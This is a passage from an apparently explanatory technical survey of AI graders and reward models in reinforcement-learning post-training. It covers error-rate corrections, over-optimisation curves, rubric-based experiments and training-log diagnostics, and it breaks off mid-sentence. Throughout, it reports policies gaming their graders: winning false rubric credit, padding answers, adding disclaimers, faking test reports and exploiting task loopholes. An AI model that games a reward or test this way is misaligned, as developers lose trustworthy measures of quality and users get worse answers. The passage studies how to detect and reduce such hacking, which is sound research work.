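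The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo label every response for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness. In 73% of pairs, it rated the two responses the same on those two features. Where it rated one response higher, it agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong. This suggests that many of the supposed errors were odd human labels, and when the researchers read pairs themselves, they often could not tell the two responses apart. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may instead share a bias. Revel and colleagues consider a shared representation plausible, and warn that using one language model to check another is circular. Nobody knows how many of the disputed labels were right, so the 26% is not an error rate.

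Some of the findings do point to the reward model. In a regression of its score on the features of the text, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text after training on the pairs, compared with 0.85 points lower without it. The reward model therefore did learn to prefer harmless text, as intended. But when another language model rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different style, keeping the meaning, agreement fell from 74% to 71%. Tone was the only feature with a significant effect. If the preferred response became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to favouring the wrong response rose by 13%. That effect is small, but a policy can easily learn to use a more positive tone.

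### Correcting a large AI-graded sample with a small human one

Developers usually have a few hundred human labels and many thousands of AI-graded outputs. The labels are too few to grade everything but enough to correct the average. If θ is the true success rate, the grader's pass rate is

pass rate = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity),

because it passes most of the good outputs and some of the bad ones. Solving for θ gives

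θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to AI graders.

Suppose the grader in the table passes 72% of 10,000 new outputs. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the true success rate is (0.72 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75, or about 69%. If specificity has fallen to 0.60 because the policy has become better at writing convincing failures, the true success rate is (0.72 + 0.60 − 1)/0.55, or about 58%. A pass rate of 78% with a specificity of 0.60 also implies a true success rate of about 69%, so a developer who didn't measure specificity again would report a six-point gain when true success hadn't improved.

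The correction can raise the result as well as lower it. With the original error rates, the pass rate is too high when true success is below 80% and too low when it is above. The pass rate also understates progress, since a 10-point gain in true success raises it by only 7.5 points.

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one looks. A standard 95% interval for 72% of 10,000 outputs is 71% to 73%, which doesn't contain the corrected value. Lee and colleagues give an interval that also accounts for uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. With the 200 labelled answers above, that interval runs from about 64% to 75%. Grading another million outputs with the AI would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

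Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. It starts with the human labels and uses the grader to adjust them:

estimate = human success rate in the labelled sample + λ · (pass rate in the large sample − pass rate in the labelled sample).

With λ at 1, the estimate is 60% + (72% − 65%) = 67%. A refined version, PPI++, chooses λ to reduce the variance, so when the grader is poor, λ shrinks towards 0 and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

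The two methods give 69% and 67% because they make different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference assumes the labelled answers are a random sample of the same outputs, so the grader's pass rate is too high by the same five points in both samples. The sensitivity/specificity correction allows the share of good answers to differ between the samples, and assumes only that the grader's pass rates for good answers and for bad answers are the same in both. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their correction stays unbiased when only the share of good answers changes, whereas the difference estimator (λ = 1) becomes biased.

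For a policy in training, it is probably better to label a fresh random sample of current outputs and use prediction-powered inference. Reusing old labels is valid only if the grader's error rates have not changed, and training can reward the policy for changing them. Fresh labels also allow a more precise estimate. If the 200 labelled answers are a random sample of 10,000 outputs, the human labels alone give the success rate to within 6.8 percentage points, the sensitivity/specificity correction to within about 6, and prediction-powered inference with the best λ to within about 4.4. Matching that last figure without the grader would take roughly 480 human labels.

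Sometimes the grader isn't worth using for this purpose. Lee and colleagues show that if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before their correction can beat an estimate made directly from the same number of human labels. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. None was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

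The formula also becomes unreliable when the grader is weak. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J, and is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. The formula divides any mistake in the pass rate or the error rates by J, so a two-point mistake becomes about 2.7 points when J is 0.75 and 20 points when J is 0.1.

J also depends on whose answers are being graded. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. On biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. With a stronger grader, Gemma 4 31B, the values were 0.18 and 0.53 on biology but close on mathematics, at 0.64 and 0.67. Fiedler found that using the grader's error rates on one model's answers to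 correct the other model's score can produce a confident but wrong result in which the better model appears worse. In simulations with J at 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, this shared correction gave results further from the truth than no correction.

This matters for training because the policy keeps changing. A developer who measures sensitivity and specificity once and reuses them for the whole run is applying the shared correction Fiedler warns about. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, and notes that even a difference statistically compatible with zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

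### Do benchmark scores predict the result of training?

Few developers measure a reward model on their own policy's answers before choosing it. Most look at a public benchmark, a collection of prompts with better and worse answers by other systems. Early evidence conflicted on whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works in use. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark were also better at picking the best of several answers to coding and mathematics problems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

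*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses with one benchmark. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, and most come from real conversations that no earlier benchmark had used. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Prompts in the Ties section, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers, which a good reward model should score about equally and above the wrong ones. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

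The researchers first used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers by an open language model, Tulu 3 8B, on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the language model's results was 0.87. They then trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. Training with very weak reward models gave poor results, but all the reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the average to about 60, so the benchmark was almost no help in choosing between them.

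Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results when they had been built from a different language model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts than those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues report the same pattern for other benchmarks. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model.

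A benchmark of existing answers is a better guide to choosing among a few samples than to training, because picking the best of 16 answers can make any given answer at most 16 times as likely. In the earlier coding example, one answer in a thousand initially contained a faked test report. Picking the best of 16 can raise that share to at most 1.6%, whereas reinforcement learning can raise it to 100%.

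The flat result for training also has a weakness. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate version of the policy across a variety of training settings. This is sensible for finding out how good a policy each reward model can produce, but it hides any harm a reward model does later in training after helping at first. A developer without trusted test results wouldn't know when to stop training.

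### A better-calibrated reward in training

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured their grader's calibration on the policy's own answers while the policy trained. The grader is a language model of about 26 billion parameters with an added component that returns a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. Here, the question was whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They asked it with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because such models tend to favour an option for its position. They then adjusted the probabilities with a two-parameter curve, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and froze the grader.

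The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Each training run had 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem, for a total of 25,600 on-policy answers. The runs differed only in their reward. One used the calibrated grader. Another used an ordinary judge with the same underlying language model, prompt and calibration procedure, but took the judge's probabilities directly from its next-token predictions. A third used the answer key, and a fourth used a coin flip. The researchers also logged the answer key's verdict in every run, which let them measure both graders' errors throughout.

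| Reward | Calibration error on-policy | Brier score on-policy | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |
| Coin flip | – | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 0.106 | 75.5% |
| Calibrated grader | 0.074 | 0.077 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The calibrated grader had about half the calibration error, and the policy it trained did as well as the one trained on the answer key. The coin flip rules out that any reward at all would have helped. But the policy trained with the calibrated grader was 1.3 points better than the one trained with the ordinary judge (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1), so the experiment doesn't show that the better reward produced a better policy.

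Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to how GRPO uses rewards. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so neither grader's scores could do much to train the policy. The calibrated grader's better ranking could help only in the remaining groups. When exactly one of the eight answers was right, the calibrated grader ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge. The graders' strictness is probably another reason. Both were somewhat too strict, the ordinary judge about twice as much, but uniform strictness or leniency doesn't affect the update. Much of the difference in calibration error may therefore have had no effect on the policy.

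The grader was less well calibrated on hard problems. The researchers trained another policy on the 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed, this time adding partial credit for correct steps before the first error. The grader gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. It marked 65% of the right answers as correct, along with 9–10% of the wrong ones throughout training. Because wrong answers were so common, around four in ten of the answers it marked correct were wrong. This policy scored 74.1% on the test problems, and the one trained with the answer key scored 75.3%. With only one run of each, the gap is too small to be conclusive.

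The false-positive rate did not rise during training, which is encouraging, but that run lasted only 50 steps, compared with 100 for the main runs. All the comparisons were in mathematics, and each rests on a single run. The grader was about 15 times larger than the policy and was built by the researchers' own company. In a separate test on programming tasks, only 74% of the answers that the grader gave a probability above 0.9 of being correct were in fact correct. The grader read the code without running it, so it couldn't detect failures that appear only in hidden tests. Fitting the two parameters to 100 labelled programming answers reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

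## Comparing the training grader with a stronger grader during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor could count their grader's mistakes throughout training because every mathematics problem came with an answer key. For tasks without one, such as medical advice and essays, developers can compare the training grader, whose scores serve as the reward, with a reference grader. The reference grader is a second AI system that is stronger than the training grader, or at least independent of it. It scores a sample of the policy's answers at intervals, and its scores never enter the reward. Many papers call these scores "gold", although the reference grader also makes mistakes.

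### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies how far a policy can optimise an imperfect reward before true quality suffers. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and recorded the large model's score as well. The large model's score is the objective by definition here, so any difference between the two scores is the small model's error.

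The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. This decline under continued optimisation is over-optimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the gain in the large model's score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants for a given small model and log is the natural logarithm. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β · d. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The gain is 1.45 at a divergence of 4, peaks at 1.79 at a divergence of 20, drops to 0.79 at 100 and reaches zero at 148. Whatever the constants, the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

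Larger reward models had a lower β, and a small change in β moves the peak a lot. If β falls from 0.4 to 0.3 in this example, the peak moves from a divergence of 20 to 106, and the gain at the peak rises from 1.79 to 3.09. For picking the best of n answers, the formula is d(α − βd) instead. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

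Random noise in the small model's scores can't produce such a fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed around zero. Among answers with a proxy score of s, the average true score is s · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). If X and Z have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point to the average true score. More noise shrinks this gain but never makes it negative. The curve can turn down only if the errors depend on what the policy writes. Gao and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to answers unlike those the small model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the small model will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

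A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but did not improve the curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also estimated the benefit of replacing the reward model during training, which *DeepSeekMath* did. If a run covers a total distance d with k successive reward models that have the same α and β, the final gain increases by β · d · log k. In the example, one reward model gives a gain of 0.79 at d = 10, and four in succession would give 6.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula and expect it to fail once the reward models change too often.

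Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model. In place of the large model's score, they used GPT-4's judgments of whether a summary was better than a human-written one. When the limit on divergence was loose, runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

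A developer can't use the formula to decide when to stop a new run, because α and β differ between graders and fitting them requires the true score. Aouad and colleagues revise the older work by tying the peak to the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues had varied this amount too, but found no tidy rule beyond a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models hardly beat chance. In the newer theory, a policy that stays within a divergence K, with a reward model trained on M comparisons, can gain at most

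σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

in true reward. Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data can't identify anything better than the best of these, and the best of n normally distributed values lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average. If p is one in a thousand, 30,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.9σ, 300,000 allow 3.6σ, and 3 million allow 4.2σ.

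Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and much smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reference score. A line in log M explained 99.0% and a line in √M explained 80.3%, so the result is better evidence that the peak grows slowly than that it grows as √(log M). The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning, which can move it much further from its starting point.

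### Two graders marking the same answers

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, looked for the same curve in rubric-based training. The policy was Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its medical training rubrics had about 30 criteria each. The training grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the reference grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that costs about 20 times as much. Every 20 steps, the policy answered a set of test prompts, and both graders marked its answers against the same rubrics. The medical test prompts were not in the training data and came from HealthBench-Hard, which uses rubrics written by physicians.

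On these medical prompts, both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training grader's score rose to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The reward on the training prompts averaged 98% over those same steps, so the reward alone did not reveal the decline. On science questions, the reference score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

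When the two graders disagreed, the training grader was almost always the more lenient one. On the medical answers at step 600, it credited 87.7% of the criteria that add points, while the reference grader credited 48.7%. For 41.5% of these criteria, the training grader gave credit and the reference grader did not. The reverse happened for only 2.5%.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the same pattern as *Rubric Dropout*. Policies trained with graders of 1.7 billion parameters all eventually earned very high rewards, but their scores from a reference grader, GPT-OSS-120B, fell. The reference scores dropped to a very low level when the training grader gave its verdicts without reasoning first. They peaked higher and fell less when it reasoned first.

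### Whether a biased reference grader could explain the split

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either grader can't cause one curve to fall while the other rises. If each grader's score is always true quality plus its own constant, the training and reference curves move in parallel.

The argument holds for more than constant shifts. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, its pass rate changes by J points for every one-point change in true success, where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The pass rates of two such graders must therefore move in the same direction if both are better than chance, though not by the same amount. If one grader has a J of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the gap between them grows by 4 points when true success rises by 10, so a widening gap alone is weak evidence that error rates have changed. But if one pass rate rises while the other falls,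 at least one grader's error rates must have changed.

A gap between the two graders' scores need not come entirely from the training grader's error. Suppose true quality stays at 50 throughout training while the policy writes long answers increasingly often. The training grader scores long answers 20 points too high, and the reference grader scores them 10 points too low. Their scores for long answers then differ by 30 points, 10 of which come from the reference grader's error.

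| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Share of long answers | 20% | 90% |
| True quality | 50 | 50 |
| Training grader's average score | 54 | 68 |
| Reference grader's average score | 48 | 41 |

The curves separate just as they did in the experiment, and a developer would wrongly conclude that quality had dropped by 7 points. The curves separate because the policy has changed how often it writes answers that the graders misjudge. Each grader would still give any particular answer the same score as before. The argument from a fixed bias therefore holds only if the bias is the same for every answer, which is a strong assumption about a language model.

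*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the answer, and noise. It defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training. By this definition, the policy in the example is hacking the reward even though quality hasn't fallen, because the training grader's average bias grows from 4 to 18. However, comparing two graders reveals only the difference between their biases.

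Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a reference grader whose errors change with the policy, and they offer two further pieces of evidence. First, in the science run, the reference grader passed fewer criteria that demanded analysis, such as comparisons, than it did in runs with their remedy. This is consistent with a real loss of substance, but it isn't an independent check because it relies on the same grader. Second, late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the maximum length. This makes a real decline in the science run very likely. The medical decline of about three points is small enough that a shift in the reference grader's errors could explain it.

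The reference grader's errors can also hide reward hacking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which policies trained on school mathematics problems raised a grader's pass rate without getting more answers right. The policies' errors also fooled graders from other model families, and the new paper reports the same result with separate, frozen graders. When this happens, the reference score rises along with the reward, and comparing them doesn't reveal the hacking. A gap between the two curves is therefore stronger evidence for a problem than the lack of a gap is against one. To find out which grader is wrong, people would have to label some of the policy's answers from before and after the peak.

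### Rewarding a random part of the rubric

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose changing which criteria count at each training step. Their method removes a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward, always leaving at least three. GRPO compares the 16 answers to each prompt with one another, so the method scores all 16 on the same remaining criteria. The training grader still marks every criterion, so the method requires no additional grading. Testing uses the whole rubric.

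Suppose two answers each beat the group's average by 6 points on the full rubric. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, for example by opening with a tidy list that satisfies "well organised". The other gains 1 point on each of six criteria. If the method drops each criterion half the time, both answers lead by 3 points on average, but the first answer's lead is either 0 or 6, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 1.2. Since the shortcut still earns as much on average, any benefit from dropping criteria has to come from making the shortcut's reward less reliable. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

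The table gives the reference scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria during training hardly changes the peak reference score but reduces the later decline. With 50% of them dropped, the share of criteria that the training grader credited and the reference rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% on medical prompts and from 37.3% to 29.5% on science. The score still declines, and stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a reference score 10 points higher than late training with dropout. Dropout is therefore more useful to someone who can't tell where the peak is.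 Dropping 60% of the criteria made the late medical score half a point lower than dropping none.

Many rubrics repeat a requirement across several criteria, which weakens the method. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, a requirement that appears in three criteria disappears completely only 12.5% of the time. A variant groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole. In the reported comparisons, this raised the late reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and three sizes of policy.

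Nearly all of these results come from single runs. The one exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with ordinary 50% dropout. The late reference score was 26.2% in one run, 3 points above the 23.2% reached without dropout, but only 23.1% in the other. The further gain of 2.8 points from grouping, in the same configuration, comes from comparing the two later runs; comparing the two earlier runs gives a loss of 1.1 points. Differences between runs could therefore explain the medical improvements. The 7-point improvement in science is harder to explain this way, but it also rests on one run of each kind.

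### False credit among newly credited criteria

A gap between two average scores doesn't reveal which criteria are responsible or whether the errors are new. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore examined the criteria that a policy had only just begun to satisfy. Their reference was a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, once with a weak training grader and once with a strong one for each subject. The weak one was again GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria before training. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, at 92.1%. (The same model served as the "gold" reference in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, so "strong" and "gold" depend on what else is in the experiment.)

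Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader credits it now but did not at the previous check. The credit is false if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria.

For a question about chest pain, two successive checks might look like this:

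| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, previous check | Training grader, now | Panel members who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency care if the pain spreads | 5 | yes | yes | 3 |
| Explains why exertion matters | 4 | no | yes | 1 |
| Asks about current medication | 3 | no | yes | 0 |
| Avoids jargon | 2 | no | yes | 3 |
| Names two other warning signs | 1 | yes | yes | 0 |

The newly credited criteria are exertion, medication and jargon, with a total weight of 9. Medication, with a weight of 3, is the only one that the whole panel rejects, so the exploitation rate is 3/9, or 33%. The false credit for warning signs doesn't count because it isn't new. The credit for exertion doesn't count as false because one panel member accepts it. If two rejections were enough to make a credit false, the rate would be 7/9, or 78%. The training grader's score for this answer has risen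 from 40% to 100%.

On medical prompts, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On science prompts, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak grader and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. The rates for medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% with the weak grader and rose by about 25 points.

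The 39% at the first check is already far above the roughly 10% of all medical criteria that the weak grader wrongly credited before training. New credit contains a larger share of errors because it excludes everything the policy could already do. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) accounts for initial errors by measuring only the rise in false credit since step 0. A similar measure for the medical result gives a rise of 26 points since the first check.

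The rate can mislead late in training. If the grader credits a borderline criterion at one check, rejects it at the next and credits it again at the third, the criterion counts as new credit twice. Such criteria make up more of the new credit once the policy has run out of real improvements, so the rate may rise even though the policy is no better at fooling the grader. The rate also doesn't measure the total amount of false credit, since 65% of a small amount of new credit can be less than 39% of a large amount.

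A test with an independent grader supports the main finding. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4.1, which was neither a training grader nor on the panel, score both medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at the end.

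The panel agreed with medical experts somewhat better than the weak grader did, but no better than the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with about 3,200 pass/fail labels from the experts, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. The weak grader scored 76.3, the strong grader 80.2, and the three panel members between 79.7 and 80.9. When the panel and the strong grader disagree, there is therefore little reason to assume that the panel is right, and much of the 15–21% may be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. The experts labelled answers by GPT-4 models to other prompts, so the comparison doesn't cover the unusual answers that a policy learns to write.

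Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a credit counts as false only if every panel member rejects it. The rates are lower bounds only if these unanimous rejections are nearly always correct. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria, so their votes are far from independent, and they may share mistakes. Running a panel at every check is also expensive, so the paper proposes a second signal, computed from the policy's own probabilities.

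### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four main runs and had GPT-5.4 describe in one sentence what the training grader had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions. The three kinds were about equally common:

- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%). The criterion asks for two things, such as advice to rest and advice to drink fluids, and the grader accepts an answer that gives only one of them.
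- Implied content treated as stated (34.6%). The answer recommends seeing a doctor soon, and the grader infers a warning about heart attacks that the answer never gives.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%). The criterion asks for a particular drug interaction, and the grader accepts a general remark about side effects.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have exploited weaknesses that were there from the start rather than finding new kinds. This interpretation is tentative because a language model wrote all the descriptions under instructions to leave out the subject matter, which would make different failures sound alike.

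Clearer instructions may not help much. The grading prompt already told the grader to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, but the most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was still accepting an answer that met only one of several required parts. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would remove the need for that instruction, though the paper doesn't test this.

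### A correctly applied rubric can still be incomplete

All these comparisons give both graders the same rubric, so they can detect when a grader misapplies a criterion but not when the rubric lacks one. To look for missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models compare answers by the original policy with answers by the medical policy trained with the strong grader, first with the rubric and then without it.

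The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they did not. Without the rubric, they also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
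| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Using a stronger grader reduced the decline in overall quality but did not prevent it. In the medical run, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science run, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight rewarded the presence of something, such as naming three symptoms or advising the reader to see a doctor. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of faults, such as false statements or invented details. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can be wrong, padded or beside the point.

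During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given the criteria's weights, the rise added 13.4 points to the rubric score and the fall subtracted less than 0.2. The effect was clearest for disclaimers. The policy met 25.6% of the criteria that required a disclaimer before training and 60.4% afterwards, yet the judges without the rubric rated its safety slightly lower.

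Giving presence and absence equal weight would still have raised the score for these answers by about 6 points, because scores on the few absence criteria in the rubrics fell only slightly. But a policy trained under different weights would have written different answers, so this doesn't show that reweighting fails.

The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either. They were instructed to rate a list of qualities, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These criteria match the trained policy's faults fairly well. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As the policy met more presence criteria, its answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Part of the fall in factual correctness therefore comes from counting errors in longer answers. A patient may still be worse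 off with four false statements than with two, but that is a judgement about what medical advice is for, and no people took part in this comparison.

HealthBench, the paper's external test, gave the opposite result. The trained policy scored 0.316, up from 0.214 before training, even though the judges without the rubric had preferred the original policy. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and 76.1% of their weight rewards the presence of content, so it may miss the same problems. On HealthBench prompts, the judges without the rubric again preferred the original policy, but by much less, with overall ratings of 4.64 before training and 4.41 after. These results don't settle whether the trained policy gives better medical advice.

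Mahmoud and colleagues list several limits. The reference consists of models, which may share mistakes with the training graders. They trained only one policy per configuration, so their error bars cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between runs. The link between presence criteria and lower quality is a correlation, which they suggest testing by reweighting criteria, adding penalties for specific faults, or updating the rubrics during training. Rubric Dropout instead removes criteria at random, which leaves the average balance between presence and absence criteria unchanged, and it can't add a criterion missing from the rubric.

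## Finding the start of reward hacking without a reference grader

Running a panel of three frontier models every 25 steps is expensive, and many developers have no better grader than the one they train with. They do have the training log, which normally records the reward, the policy's answers, the length of those answers and the KL divergence from the starting model. If the policy has begun to exploit the grader, the log probably contains evidence of it, but developers can't detect the exploitation from the reward curve alone.

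The reward curve rises both when the policy does better work and when the grader accepts more of its bad answers. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs that went wrong, describes one in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The book covers rewards computed by programs, such as unit tests and exact-match checks, so the problem isn't limited to AI graders.

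### Cheap signals in the training log

When reward rises and test results fall, Verma advises looking first at the components of the reward and at the agent's behaviour. Suppose a search agent earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for each search it runs. If accuracy drops from 50% to 40% while the average number of searches rises from one to four, the average total reward rises from 0.7 to 1.2. Plotting the two components separately shows that the extra reward comes from searches. With a rubric, the components are the criteria, though the score on a single criterion can also rise through false credit.

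Evaluating the policy on held-out tasks, which it never trains on, is the most informative of the easily collected signals if the tasks have trusted answers. However, these evaluations are often too small. Verma mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew to 500 samples. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 samples and about 4.4 with 500, so the smaller test would miss most real declines. An AI system that grades the evaluation may also share the training grader's biases.

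Response length is easy to log. In a practitioner's guide, *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay (2025) calls it one of the earliest signs of reward hacking, often appearing hundreds of steps before more obvious failures. He suggests investigating any change of more than 30% in average length or 50% in its variance. These rules of thumb would raise many alarms. In the four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers became 4.1 and 2.4 times as long with the weak graders, and 2.8 and 1.6 times as long with the strong ones. The 30% rule would have flagged all four runs, including the two in which the reference score kept improving almost to the end.

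Diversity is harder to interpret. One measure is entropy, −Σ p · ln(p), where p is the probability of each possible output. If a policy uses four openings equally often, the entropy is 1.39. If it uses one 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A drop may mean the policy has settled on a template that the grader scores highly, or that it has found the right way to begin. Verma holds that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's existing abilities but doesn't expand them, in which case successful training should reduce diversity too. The variance of answer length is a cruder measure. von Csefalvay treats a collapse in this variance as a sign of a single template, even if the average length is stable.

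He calls the KL divergence perhaps the most important diagnostic, but warns against relying on it alone. It measures how far the policy has moved, and a policy has to move to improve. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems with and without a loophole in the task. The KL divergence and the length of the model's reasoning changed in similar ways in both runs, so a developer could not have used either to tell which policy was cheating.

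Sudden changes in these signals are still useful for deciding which answers to read. But none of them measures quality.

### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that relates more closely to quality and still needs no second grader. A policy in rubric-based training never sees the rubric, only the reward that the grader computes from it. At each check, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write answers with the criteria in view. They then compute how probable the same policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it. The self-internalisation gap is

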